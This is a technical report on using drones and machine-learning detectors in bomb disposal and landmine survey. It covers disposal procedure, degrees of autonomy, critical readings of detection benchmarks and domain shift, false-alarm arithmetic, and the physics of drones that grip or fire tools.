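# AI-supported drones for finding and disposing of explosives: autonomy, human oversight and operational risk

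## How explosive threats are handled, and where drones come in

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the work of finding, identifying, making safe and removing explosive devices. Armies, police bomb squads and civilian clearance organisations respond to objects ranging from shells left over from old wars to bags forgotten on station platforms. These teams have long sent ground robots (wheeled, tracked and, recently, legged) towards a suspicious object before sending a person. Many now also send drones. In this report, "drone" means an uncrewed aircraft, usually a small, battery-powered one with several rotors and a camera. On some projects, machine-learning software searches the drone's pictures for mines and munitions. A few prototype drones carry a gripper, cutter or other tool to act on the device.

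Improvised explosive devices (IEDs), bombs built outside regular munitions production, are some of the hardest objects to handle. A technician who finds an artillery shell can usually look up the model, but there is no manual for an IED. According to the definition in *Improvised Device Clearance Good Practice Guide 2020 Edition* (2021), a notice from the Center for International Stabilization and Recovery (CISR), IEDs may contain military parts but are normally made from other components. The responder therefore starts without knowing what is inside.

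Distance is the main protection. Blast pressure drops steeply with distance, and fragments spread out, so the chance that one hits a person falls roughly with the square of the distance. Discussing an underwater robot for destroying sea mines, Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter called it a fundamental principle of disposal "to use remote means whenever possible" (Royal Navy, 2026). The British Army's disposal teams go out on more than 2,500 calls a year in the United Kingdom, according to UA.News' *British Army acquires bomb disposal robots*, which relays a report by the UK Defence Journal. In the parliamentary exchange behind that report, an MP said that 23 disposal specialists died during the conflict in Northern Ireland.

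### One suspected device, from report to all-clear

The *Improvised Explosive Device Clearance Good Practice Guide* (2021), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), follows the international standards for mine clearance and divides a disposal task into five phases: arrival and first questions, detailed questioning and threat assessment, evaluation and planning, execution, and final disposal with a report. GICHD wrote the guide for trained staff in humanitarian clearance, so it applies to police and military work only in outline. For example, a police squad may arrive while a timer is still running, a situation GICHD says humanitarian teams should not face. In the United States, the *Security and Resiliency Guide* (2024), from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives public bomb squads the job of diagnosing suspicious items and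 rendering them safe, which means stopping a device from functioning before anyone moves or destroys it.

In one of the guide's examples, an armed group has left several IEDs in an abandoned hospital, including one in a doorway on the third floor. Fighting has damaged the building, and debris blocks the way in.

The disposal operator first asks whoever found the device what it looks like, where it lies and how far people have already moved back. The operator then checks the cordon, the boundary of the area the team clears of people while it deals with the device. GICHD cites a common rule of thumb, "be quick to implement a cordon and slow to reduce it". The team works from a control point that must stay safe if the device goes off and, GICHD adds, should preferably be out of its direct line of sight. A solid wall between the operator and the bomb stops fragments but also blocks the view,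 which is the first reason to want a camera that can move.

The operator is not the only person at risk. Residents may live inside the cordon, and an adequate cordon can be hard to set up in a town. Searchers, medics, sentries and people from other agencies may be working nearby, and some clearance staff may stay inside the danger area if they have suitable protection. GICHD wants each group briefed separately. Medics need to know the evacuation route, while sentries need to know what to do when someone enters the cordon and that they should not run towards an unexpected explosion. The guide assigns sentries to watch the cordon and states no role for drones in that task. A drone could plausibly help, since its camera can cover alleys and back doors that a sentry at a roadblock cannot see. But someone has to watch the video, and one drone cannot film the perimeter and the doorway at the same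 time.

The next step is to inspect the device remotely. In the case GICHD describes, debris makes the hospital's upper floors virtually inaccessible to a ground robot, but a drone can fly up to the third floor and film the device in the doorway. GICHD considers this kind of close inspection one of two key roles for drones. The other is confirming from a distance that an action against the device has worked.

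The drone's pictures help the operator assess the threat. The operator rates how likely each possible trigger is (a timer, a person at a distance, or the victim) as high, medium or low, based on the ground, the intended target, the armed group's known abilities, and witness descriptions or camera images of the device. Drone footage can show the ground and the device, but it reveals little about the intended target or the group's abilities. If the drone takes many overlapping photographs, software can also combine them into a three-dimensional model of the building, which the team can use to measure a doorway or plan a route without going in.

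An ordinary photograph shows only the outside of an object, so some teams use portable X-ray equipment to find out whether a closed container holds a bomb. The equipment has a source on one side of the object and an image plate on the other. GICHD lists as one benefit that an X-ray can show an object is harmless, which spares the owner needless damage. A person or machine has to put the plate in place, which a camera drone cannot do.

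The operator plans at the control point, never beside the device, where stress leads to bad plans. GICHD ranks the options from least to most risky: fully remote action, semi-remote action and work by hand. In semi-remote action, the operator sets up equipment near the device and then works it from a safe distance. For each step, the operator writes down the most likely result and the worst one. In the GICHD guide's sample plan, a ground robot brings up and fires a disruptor, a tool that quickly breaks a device apart from a distance to stop it functioning. The operator walks forward only after a remote check. The worst result listed for the first step is that the device detonates, so the cordon has to be complete before anyone acts.

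In the hospital, this plan fails at the first step because the robot cannot get upstairs. GICHD does not describe what happens next, but presumably someone has to carry the tool up on foot, come back and fire it from the control point. GICHD accepts this kind of manual approach but advises against manual action, in which the operator physically changes the device while standing next to it. With the drone, the operator knows more before climbing the stairs but still has to climb them. A drone that could carry the tool would remove that need. GICHD mentions prototypes that can act on a device, though it says the drones humanitarian teams fly are mainly for viewing.

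After the action the team waits, since a misfire can leave a device that functions late. The drone's second role is then to inspect the result. GICHD gives the example of a large IED that a tool has just thrown out of a car boot, where the parts may lie over a wide area. A drone gets there quickly and shows the whole scene, including where the parts are and whether they have separated. If the video shows that the attempt failed, the team can plan again before anyone walks into the danger area. After an unplanned explosion, GICHD likewise recommends waiting, inspecting the site by drone or robot, then making a new plan and briefing the community.

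GICHD's procedure requires the operator to check at the target in person before confirmation is complete, even when the picture is clear. Drones used under this procedure can spare operators some approaches and make the others better informed, but they cannot take people out of danger entirely.

The team completes the task by disposing of any remaining explosive material and filing a report. People may return once the team lifts the cordon. Some danger, called residual risk, remains after a team declares a search or disposal task finished. For example, there may be a component under the rubble or a second device that nobody reported.

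### Searching land for many targets

Mine action is the civilian work of surveying and clearing land of mines and unexploded munitions. Unlike a bomb squad sent to a known address, a mine-action team may have to use old maps and residents' memories to work out which fields in a whole district are dangerous and which are only suspect. The first stage is the non-technical survey, in which staff map hazardous areas from direct and indirect evidence. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA) has cleared land in Ukraine since 2022 and has nearly 400 operational staff there. It flies drones extensively at this stage, according to NPA's *Quantifying the Impact of AI-augmented Drone Imagery Analysis on Non-Technical Survey*.

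In a survey, the drone flies back and forth over land where nobody has yet reported a particular object. Software joins its photographs into a terrain model and an orthophoto, an image with the geometry of a map. The Serbian Mine Action Centre's *UAS application in NTS* (2026) documents a 36-hour course, held that February, on how to lay risk indicators over such images, outline suspected areas and plan clearance. GICHD also recommends using drones to view a site from all sides, including through the windows of buildings, before a search team goes in. Fardoulis, of the University of Bristol, lists progress reports during clearance and live video during disposal as further uses, so one aircraft may support both a survey and a bomb technician on the same day.

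Flights over large areas produce more pictures than people can comfortably examine, so detection software marks those that may show a mine or a shell, and an analyst checks them. The software's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. The Institute for Security Studies' *New technologies to address explosive hazards in Africa* describes great potential to release land faster this way. Funding fell significantly in 2025, with African programmes hit particularly hard, which makes faster release more welcome, but the potential described is still a forecast, and the shortage of money doesn't make it more likely to come true. Cameras also miss buried explosives that leave no trace on the surface. To find these, researchers are studying drones that carry metal detectors and ground-penetrating radar, according to GICHD's *Unmanned systems*.

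Mistakes in bomb disposal and mine survey also have different consequences. A street stays closed for an afternoon if a bomb squad treats a harmless bag as a bomb, but a mine that a survey misses stays in a field that a family may then plough, with no cordon to protect them.

In practice the two kinds of work overlap. A single clearance site can include buildings, roads, open ground and confined spaces, and GICHD notes that armed groups lay IEDs both singly and in regular patterns, like a minefield. When a searcher finds one, the search stops there and the disposal sequence begins. The best method still depends on the number of devices and on whether anyone needs the parts as evidence, as police looking for a bomber would. *Mechanical Equipment in IED Clearance* (2021), an account of the United Nations' emergency response in Iraq, argues that the number of devices there called for speed and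 that nobody needed the parts as evidence. It therefore sees clear potential advantages in heavy machinery over manual methods.

### Drones and ground robots compared

GICHD finds that drones cover ground far faster than ground vehicles and can reach rooftops and places beyond walls and ditches. Rubble is a serious obstacle for ground robots, as in the damaged hospital. GICHD describes operators walking forward to lift a robot over an obstruction, then walking back to resume remote control, even though the robot is meant to keep them at a distance. Bad weather, however, grounds drones sooner than it stops other remote equipment. Some manufacturers also use software locks to prevent their drones from flying in conflict areas, so a clearance organisation has to apply to unlock each aircraft by serial number.

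Ground robots can lift more than small drones. The New Indian Express' *Delhi Police explores robotic bomb disposal systems amid growing security concerns* reported that, at a demonstration for the Delhi police, a representative of Hi-Tech Robotics Systems presented a robot of about 110 kg that lifts 10 to 15 kg, and that a rival Irish machine, the Avenger, can lift up to 50 kg. These figures come from a sales event, but a small drone usually weighs 20 kg or less in total, so the Avenger could in principle pick up the whole aircraft. A robot can also use its strength for what GICHD calls intrusive reconnaissance, pushing aside a harmless-looking object to see what is behind it, which most drones cannot do.

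Hovering also limits a drone's endurance because it takes energy to stay up. Small battery-powered models typically fly for well under an hour, while the Indian robot's maker claims it runs for four. A ground robot can also park in front of a doorway and film it through the whole waiting period, but a drone has to land somewhere or fly home for a fresh battery.

Steadiness matters most when a machine touches something. When a ground robot's arm pushes against an object, the ground takes up the reaction force. A drone in flight is pushed back instead, and its motors have to correct for that and for the wind at the same time. Its rotors also blow air downwards, which is undesirable and possibly dangerous near a device of unknown sensitivity.

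A robot also saves waiting time, which a drone that only films does not. GICHD explains that a team using a robot can carry out several actions in a row and wait only once before the final check by hand, whereas with manual or semi-remote methods it has to wait after each action.

Price is the strongest practical argument for drones. The Seattle police bomb squad paid $360,000 for a legged robot, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026), and GICHD says drones cost much less than a commercial disposal robot. But the price difference overstates the drone's advantage, because a cheap camera drone does only part of the robot's work. Teams that can afford both have good reason to use both. GICHD sees advantages in sending a drone to check the result even when a robot has placed the tool.

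### Four degrees of autonomy

How much either machine does by itself is a separate matter. Four degrees cover most of what disposal teams use or researchers propose:

- Teleoperation: a person at a distance directly controls the machine's movements.
- Automatic flight with manual decisions: the drone follows a route that a person has set, and people decide what the pictures mean and what to do about them.
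- Supervised autonomy: the machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Action without approval: the machine selects an action and takes it, and nobody has to agree first.

Ten years ago, disposal robots mostly belonged to the first group. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) describes technicians steering them by remote control, mainly to inspect objects and deliver explosive charges. It predicts that more autonomy will shorten the task and might let one technician run several vehicles, in the air and on the ground. Direct control is tiring, and *HADRON* (2024), a paper on military drones, notes that flying by a video screen still takes the operator's full attention. It also cites work in which one expert controls several drones, with the warning that coordination becomes harder as their number grows.

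The degrees of autonomy apply to functions, so a single machine can combine several. McFadyen, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Assisted Control for Semi-Autonomous Power Infrastructure Inspection using Aerial Vehicles*, built a drone for inspecting electricity poles. The operator steers, optical sensors measure where the pole is, and software adjusts the operator's commands to keep a safe distance. Strictly speaking, the software acts without approval every time it alters a command. Hardly anyone would object, since an unnecessary correction usually just means that a picture is taken from slightly too far away.

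A disposal mission could combine autonomous and manual steps. For example, the drone photographs a road while flying a set pattern by itself. Software flags eleven of the photographs, and a technician dismisses ten. The technician then takes over the controls and flies in for a closer look at what the last one shows. If the aircraft carries a disposal tool, the technician later positions and fires it manually. Calling the drone "autonomous" would accurately describe the survey flight but not the use of the tool, which is the only step that could set off an explosion.

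Supervised autonomy is harder to judge, because the power to stop a machine is useful only if the operator has time to use it. An operator can interrupt a search flight at any moment, but firing a disruptor is instant and irreversible. A supervisor who can intervene only after the machine has decided to fire has, in effect, no say, so a person has to approve actions of this kind beforehand.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

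Tests on image collections measure how well software finds targets in pictures whose contents the testers already know. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that the system finds, and the false alarm rate is how often it flags a place where there is no target. Developers can usually raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms, so either figure alone is not very informative. Such tests are good for comparing two programs on equal terms, but they cannot guarantee the same result elsewhere because of domain shift, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which it is used, such as snow where the training pictures had grass.

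Laboratory work on grippers, cutters and disabling tools can show that a mechanism can work and what forces it involves, but not how often it would work outdoors, in wind, on an object no one has seen before.

Field trials come closer to that. In a seeded trial, the organisers plant targets at known positions so they can count what the system missed, which is seldom possible in real operations. These trials tend to use few targets, though, so their results are weaker evidence than they seem. A system that finds all of 30 planted targets could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true miss rate of nearly one in ten. Staged demonstrations are weaker still, because they show only that something worked at least once, on a day the organisers chose.

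Experiments with operators can isolate causes because researchers decide which display or degree of automation each operator gets. They are suited to studying problems such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Their results may not carry over to real operations, because volunteers using a simulator know that nothing will explode.

Live operations are more realistic than experiments but usually have no comparison group. NPA says its analysis of AI-assisted surveys in Ukraine establishes neither causal mechanisms nor statistically rigorous correlations. Accident reports can reconstruct in detail how one failure happened, but calculating an accident rate also requires a count of the flights without accidents. Rules and standards set out what operators must do, but only observation can show whether crews do it when they are tired or working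 in the rain.

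## Tests of AI detection on image collections

The software that searches drone photographs for mines is usually an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label, such as "butterfly mine", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers train the network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around every visible mine, then test it on other pictures.

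A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. The first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into textures and shapes. For many positions in the picture, the last layers calculate a box around a possible object and a score for how well it fits each label. The YOLO family of detectors ("You Only Look Once") does this in a single pass, which makes it fast. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first picks out regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Several boxes often cover the same object, so a clean-up step normally keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it.

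The developer then sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Suppose a picture shows two mines and a stone. The detector scores a mine in the open at 0.9, the stone at 0.55 and a mine half under leaves at 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the software flags only the mine in the open. At 0.5 it also flags the stone, and at 0.3 it flags the second mine as well. No threshold flags both mines without the stone, so separating them would take a better detector or a better picture.

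The scores often aren't probabilities, even though they look like them. Unless someone has checked the scores against comparable pictures and adjusted them, a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such boxes contain a mine.

Testers count the software's box as a find if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The area the two boxes share must usually be at least half of the area they cover together. Besides recall, testers report precision, the share of the software's boxes that contain a real target. Many papers also report mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over the whole range of thresholds and then over the types of mine. It is useful for ranking detectors, but an mAP of 90% doesn't mean that the software finds 90% of the mines.

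In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold at the value that best balanced precision and recall on a separate set of images. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a mine survey would be unlikely to weigh precision and recall equally, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection while a missed mine can kill someone. Lekhak and colleagues therefore want field users to choose thresholds based on risk, after estimating how many false alarms to expect per area surveyed.

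### How many pixels a mine fills

A detector can only use detail that the camera has recorded. For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is:

ground resolution = pixel size × height ÷ focal length

A camera with pixels 0.0025 mm wide and a focal length of 10 mm covers 1 cm of ground per pixel at a height of 40 m, and 0.25 cm at 10 m. A mine 12 cm across is therefore 12 pixels wide when photographed from 40 m and 48 pixels wide from 10 m. If the mine is square, it fills 144 pixels from 40 m and 2,304 from 10 m. Twelve pixels across may be enough to show that something is there, but they give little detail for telling a mine from a stone of the same size.

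Surveying a field from lower down takes longer. At 10 m the camera covers a strip a quarter as wide as at 40 m, so the drone has to make about four times as many passes.

Software can discard some of the resolution that a camera captures. The YOLO detectors in *SULAND_v2* work on images of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to that size reduces the 12-pixel mine to about two pixels wide. Cutting the photograph into tiles and searching each one avoids this loss but takes more computing.

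### What each sensor detects

Most of the tests use ordinary colour cameras because they are cheap and light. Other sensors measure different properties, and each misses different things.

| Sensor | What it measures | What hides a target |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Visible light: shape, colour, shadow | Soil, leaves, camouflage, darkness, motion blur |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | Equal temperature of target and ground, vegetation, depth of burial |
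| Multispectral camera | Light in a few separate bands, often including near-infrared | Soil and leaves, or a surface that reflects like its surroundings |
| Hyperspectral camera | Light in hundreds of narrow bands | Soil and leaves, dirt on the target, poor light |
| Magnetometer | Distortions of the Earth's magnetic field by iron and steel | Plastic or wooden construction, distance, scrap metal, the drone's own magnetism |
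| Ground-penetrating radar | Radio echoes from boundaries between materials below the surface | Wet or clay soil, rough ground, roots and stones, materials that resemble the soil |

A thermal camera can detect a mine because the mine warms and cools at a different rate from the soil. The contrast tends to be strongest while temperatures are changing. Between the warm and cool parts of the day, the mine and soil reach the same temperature and the mine fades from the image, which specialists call thermal crossover. Vegetation adds its own heat patterns. *MineInsight* (Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues, 2025) lists one collection of 96 thermal images, taken every 15 minutes for 24 hours. Its makers first cleared the test areas of vegetation to reduce this noise, but few suspected minefields are so clear.

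Multispectral and hyperspectral cameras help tell materials apart. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and many green plastics do not, so a mine that blends into grass in a colour photograph may stand out in a near-infrared image. A hyperspectral camera records enough bands to give each material a kind of signature. But both cameras measure light reflected from surfaces, so at best they pick up indirect signs of a buried mine, such as disturbed soil.

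Drones can carry magnetometers and radar to find buried objects. A magnetometer responds to steel shells but may miss a plastic mine with little steel, and the signal from a small object weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so the drone has to fly low. Radar can also detect plastic if it differs enough from the surrounding soil. Low radio frequencies reach deeper, and high ones show finer detail. In *Automated Airborne Ordnance Detection Via Data Fusion*, Kuru, Ansell and colleagues combine a magnetometer with radar antennas centred on 200, 400 and 800 MHz so that one survey covers shallow and deep targets. They claim high accuracy and far fewer false alarms but give no figures for either claim, so the case for combining the sensors rests more on physics than on test results.

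The same target can also become harder or easier to see over time. For *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) photographed a field where their partners had placed about 143 inert munitions a year earlier. Vegetation had begun to cover some of the surface mines, rainwater had flooded several objects, and some buried ones had resurfaced. A survey therefore shows a field only as it was on that day, and tests on images taken just after the mines are laid out are likely to overstate how well the software works.

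### Trained in Italy, tested in the United States

The benchmark results below come from two groups, at the Rochester Institute of Technology and George Mason University. All the tests used inert mines, replicas or simulated images. Only *SULAND_v2* tested detectors at a site that was not in the training images, which makes it the only direct measure of domain shift.

The collection holds 33,771 colour pictures of two small mines, the PFM-1 ("butterfly") and the PMA-2 ("starfish"). The pictures are video frames from a camera on a ground robot, closer to the ground than most drones fly. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector on 22,756 frames from Italy, where the mines lay on grass and gravel. They tested each version on 3,743 other Italian frames and on 4,436 frames from the United States, which differed in vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and in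 the mines' size and colour.

Every version did worse in the United States. Five of them show the range:

| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 85% | 40% | 46% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 70% | 18% | 54% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76% | 36% | 98% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75% | 60% | 79% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 81% | 68% | 88% |

YOLOv12-Small had the highest mAP on the Italian images but missed 60% of the labelled mines in the American ones. A buyer relying on the Italian scores would have passed over RF-DETR-Large, whose performance held up best on the American images. RF-DETR-Large is much slower, processing about 22 images a second against 401 for YOLOv12-Small on the same powerful processor, but this hardly matters if an analyst examines the survey images after the drone lands.

 

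D-FINE-XLarge drew no box around almost two-thirds of the mines, but nearly all the boxes it did draw were correct, so an analyst who checked only those boxes might well come to trust it.

Even the American precision figures are probably higher than a real survey would produce. About 81% of the US frames contain a mine, against 27% of the Italian test frames, so the detectors had few empty frames in which to raise false alarms. In a real survey, most frames are empty. The number of frames also overstates the amount of evidence, because neighbouring video frames show the same mine in nearly the same view. However, this repetition means that a detector that misses a mine in one frame may still find it in another.

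A lower threshold might have improved the results somewhat, since Lekhak and colleagues had set the thresholds on Italian frames. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the whole drop, because mAP covers the full range of thresholds, and for YOLOv12-Small it fell from 91% to 47%.

Labeling errors would have caused some of the poor results abroad in earlier tests. Lekhak and colleagues checked the original version of the collection and found mines without bounding boxes, boxes without mines and, throughout the American part, the names of the two mines swapped. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original labels had an average mAP of 10% on the American frames. Swapping the names back raised the score of the same predictions to 35%. With all labels corrected and the detectors retrained, the averages were 87.5% in Italy and 43% in the United States, a large gap that bad labels could not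 explain.

An earlier study of drone pictures had a similar result. According to Lekhak and colleagues, Baur and colleagues found that accuracy on the butterfly mine fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when they switched from a partly withheld test set to a completely withheld one.

Neither result identifies the cause, because place, plants, light, camera angle and the look of the mines all changed together in *SULAND_v2*. Isolating one of these factors would require pictures in which only that factor varies. RF-DETR-Large's lead also comes from a single new site, and another detector might do better in snow or on ploughed soil. A clearance organisation therefore needs test pictures from its own kind of terrain before it relies on any published score.

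### Mine size, height and heat

*AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025) is a collection of drone images of 21 inert mines laid on the surface at a site in Leavenworth, Kansas. The drone carried a colour camera and a thermal camera side by side, and filmed the mines in January and May, at three times of day, from heights of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m.

The collection's 12,078 pictures show 1,098 separate views, each in eleven versions ranging from pure colour to pure thermal in steps of 10%. Software makes the blends by laying a partly transparent thermal image over the colour image. At 30% thermal, for example, each pixel is roughly 0.7 times the colour value plus 0.3 times the thermal value. The test set contains 120 separate views, five for each combination of height, month and time of day.

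Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, trained three generations of YOLO on this material. Their main result is an mAP of 86.8% for the newest, YOLOv11, but its scores for the four types of mine average only 41.8%. An mAP should equal the average over the types, so the 86.8% is hard to interpret. It is also not the share of mines found, which is the detector's recall and was 58.7%.

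The scores by type and height, averaged over the YOLO detectors, are more informative:

| Type of mine | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank, plastic | 89% | 72% | 59% | 50% |
| Anti-tank, metal | 87% | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Anti-personnel, plastic | 45% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| Anti-personnel, metal | 40% | 17% | 15% | 4% |

Anti-tank mines in this collection are three to six times larger than anti-personnel mines, which are the ones a person on foot sets off. The pattern is what the resolution formula predicts. The thermal camera spread 336 pixels over a 45-degree view, which works out at about 1.2 cm of ground per pixel from 5 m and 5 cm from 20 m. At the greater height, a 12 cm mine is between two and three pixels wide. (The paper's conclusion calls the gap between large and small mines 28-fold, but the scores it quotes, 67.5% and 19.3%, differ by a factor of 3.5.)

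These averages include detectors trained on pictures from only one time of day. The best combination, YOLOv11 trained on both months, reached an mAP of 96.5% and a recall of 84.5%. Training on January alone gave an mAP of 84.6%. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that varied training pictures matter more than the choice of detector. This is plausible, but the January set was also much smaller, with 1,738 pictures against 10,758, and the test covered both months.

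Adding thermal data to colour images barely changed the score, which averaged 51.1% across mine types for colour alone, 51.2% with 10% thermal and 14.5% for thermal alone. When Gallagher and colleagues compared YOLOv11 with three other designs after a shorter training run, YOLOv11 and RF-DETR did best on colour alone. Thermal imaging may still be useful for finding mines, because the test conditions favoured colour. The thermal camera had far fewer pixels than the colour camera, the detectors had first been trained on ordinary colour photographs, and every mine lay in plain view on the surface, where a colour camera has the advantage.

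The results on time of day are too unstable to guide a flight plan. January afternoons had the best average score of the six periods in the main comparison but the worst in the comparison of four designs. The paper attributes the worst score to thermal crossover and long shadows. At noon in May, when the ground was hot, the score fell from 95% at 5 m to 45.5% at 20 m, a pattern that does fit the physics.

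The detectors scored higher on plastic anti-tank mines than on metal ones, which Gallagher and colleagues attribute to the way plastic holds its temperature. Another explanation is that the detectors probably had far more examples of plastic anti-tank mines to learn from, since these made up 67% of the labelled mines in the test set and ten of the 21 mines in the field.

Gallagher and colleagues think the method is mature enough to seriously consider using for anti-tank mines on the surface, though not as the only method where both kinds of mine are present. Their caution about using it alone is well supported, but their view of its readiness for surface anti-tank mines is optimistic, because every test picture showed the same mines at the same site as the training pictures. The drop between Italy and the United States suggests that the score could fall at a different site.

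### Measuring when the software is unsure

A detector that sometimes fails on unfamiliar ground would be more useful if it warned when its answers were unreliable. An ordinary confidence score is a poor warning because a network can give a high score to a wrong answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) tried Monte Carlo dropout.

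Dropout means switching off randomly chosen units of a network, commonly during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one unit. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. The software runs the same picture through the network many times, 100 in this study, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the answer, and their variance, which measures how far they spread around that average, is the uncertainty. If the answer swings between "grenade" and "rocket" from run to run, the uncertainty is high and a person should look at the picture.

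The researchers used 5,952 simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. The network classified all 248 unaltered test pictures correctly, though it was less certain about some than others. The test was easy because every picture showed one of the four kinds of object, so the network didn't have to search a field for them or rule out harmless objects such as stones.

The published examples also show that a cut-off would be hard to set. One noisy picture that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, while three wrong answers had values between 0.278 and 0.555. A cut-off low enough to catch those errors would also send the correct answer back for checking. The wrong answers came from pictures that the researchers had deliberately altered, and such changes can mislead image-recognition software even when people see nothing unusual. Lekhak and colleagues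 present the work as a proof of concept and leave cut-offs to later tests on real pictures.

An uncertainty score attached to a detection box can help an analyst decide which boxes to examine first, but a mine the detector misses has no box and therefore no score. In the American frames of *SULAND_v2*, missed mines were the main problem for many detectors. A warning about missed mines would have to apply to whole images or stretches of ground, for instance by marking terrain unlike anything in the training set.

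### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

Mines take up very little of a field, and some common performance measures hide how this affects a detector's results. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) searched hyperspectral images of the year-old test field for seven inert butterfly mines, which together filled 248 pixels at about 1.29 cm per pixel. Four statistical methods compared the light from each pixel with the mine's known spectral signature.

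Over the full scene, three of the four methods scored above 0.99 out of 1 on AUC, the chance that a random mine pixel gets a higher score than a random background pixel. But the average precision of all four was between 0.04 and 0.23. The two measures can differ this much because only 248 of the scene's roughly 5.9 million pixels are mine pixels. If a method found all 248 but wrongly flagged one background pixel in a thousand, it would produce about 5,900 false alarms, and only 4% of the pixels it flagged would be mine pixels.

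Detection scores depend heavily on how much background the scene includes. Average precision for one method, ACE, rose from 0.16 to 0.74 when the researchers cropped the scene to the area around the butterfly mines. Cropping removed most of the confusing objects, including the survey markers that had caused the biggest false alarms. On a separate test area, a small neural network scored 0.81 and ACE scored 0.69. The network had been trained on five of the mines and was tested on the other two, at the same site. Two mines are too few to settle which method is better.

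The same arithmetic applies to a survey. Suppose a field is divided into 10,000 one-metre squares, 20 of which contain one munition each, and that the software finds 90% of the munitions and raises a false alarm in 1% of the empty squares. The assumed 90% is higher than the recall of any detector in *SULAND_v2*, even in Italy.

The software finds 18 munitions and misses 2. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 empty squares, so the team has roughly 118 squares to inspect, about 15% of which contain a munition. Even so, the team can begin with far fewer squares than the full 10,000.

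Before the survey, one square in 500 held a munition. Two munitions remain in the 9,882 unflagged squares, or about one in 4,900. The risk in each unflagged square is therefore about a tenth of what it was before the survey, but the unflagged land is not clear of munitions.

The result depends mostly on recall. With a recall of 40%, close to YOLOv12-Small's result in the United States, the software would miss 12 of the 20 munitions, and the unflagged land would be less than twice as safe as before. Lowering the threshold might raise recall to 95%, but if false alarms rose to 5% of empty squares, the team would have about 500 of them to inspect and would find only one more munition. If the field held only 2 munitions, the software would still raise about 100 false alarms at the original setting, more than 50 for each munition found.

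Missed munitions are more likely to lie under leaves, in shadow or below the soil than on open ground, so some unflagged squares are much more dangerous than the average. Whatever hid a munition from the camera on the first flight is probably still there, so a second flight with the same camera would not cut the misses from 10% to 1%. That reduction assumes each flight misses munitions at random. A different sensor has a better chance of finding them. For example, a magnetometer flown low could detect a steel shell in long grass.

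## Laboratory work on drones that grip, cut or disable a device

A drone that drifts 10 cm in a gust can still take a usable picture, but if its gripper is closed around a suspicious bag, the same drift tugs the bag. *CAPTURER* (2026), a paper on a flying arm for fast grasping, notes that most aerial robots are still used for sensing and that physical contact remains considerably harder. Research on flying grippers and arms, known as aerial manipulation, mostly involves bottles, boxes, bricks and power lines. Very little of it concerns bombs, so it takes some care to work out which results would apply to them.

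### Why contact from the air is difficult

On an ordinary drone with several rotors, all the propellers push in the same direction, so the drone has to lean in order to move sideways or press against something:

tan(lean) = sideways force ÷ weight

A 10 kg drone weighs about 98 N. To press sideways with 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water, it must lean almost 6 degrees, which moves a tool fixed half a metre below its centre by about 5 cm. Some drones have propellers that are fixed at an angle or can tilt, so they can push sideways while staying level, but these drones use more energy.

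A tool that sticks out to one side also tips the drone. For a 1 kg tool half a metre off-centre:

torque = mass × gravity × distance = 1 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.5 m ≈ 4.9 N·m

If the rotors sit half a metre from the drone's centre on each side, those on the heavy side must produce about 4.9 N more lift and those on the light side 4.9 N less. The correction has to change whenever the arm moves. If the drone drops the tool, the torque vanishes at once, but the motors keep correcting for it until the controller reacts, and the drone tips the other way. Picking up an object of unknown weight, such as an IED that nobody can weigh beforehand, causes the same disturbance in reverse.

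Firing something from a drone pushes the drone back. A recoil of 5 N·s (for example, 50 N for a tenth of a second) gives a 10 kg drone a speed of 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 m/s. At that speed it moves 10 cm in 0.2 seconds, unless the motors slow it. The drone also starts to rotate if the recoil force doesn't pass through its centre of mass.

A 30 kg drone would move only about 3 cm, but a heavier drone needs more lift and so blows more air at whatever lies below. In the simplest theory of rotors, the speed of the air passing through them is:

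air speed = √(lift ÷ (2 × air density × rotor area))

A hovering 10 kg drone with 0.7 m² of rotor area pushes air down through its rotors at about 7.6 m/s, and the stream speeds up to roughly 15 m/s further down. That is the speed of a near gale, enough to lift plastic sheeting or shift a loose wire. Close to the ground the air spreads sideways, which changes the lift and makes it harder for the drone to hold a steady height just as the tool reaches the object.

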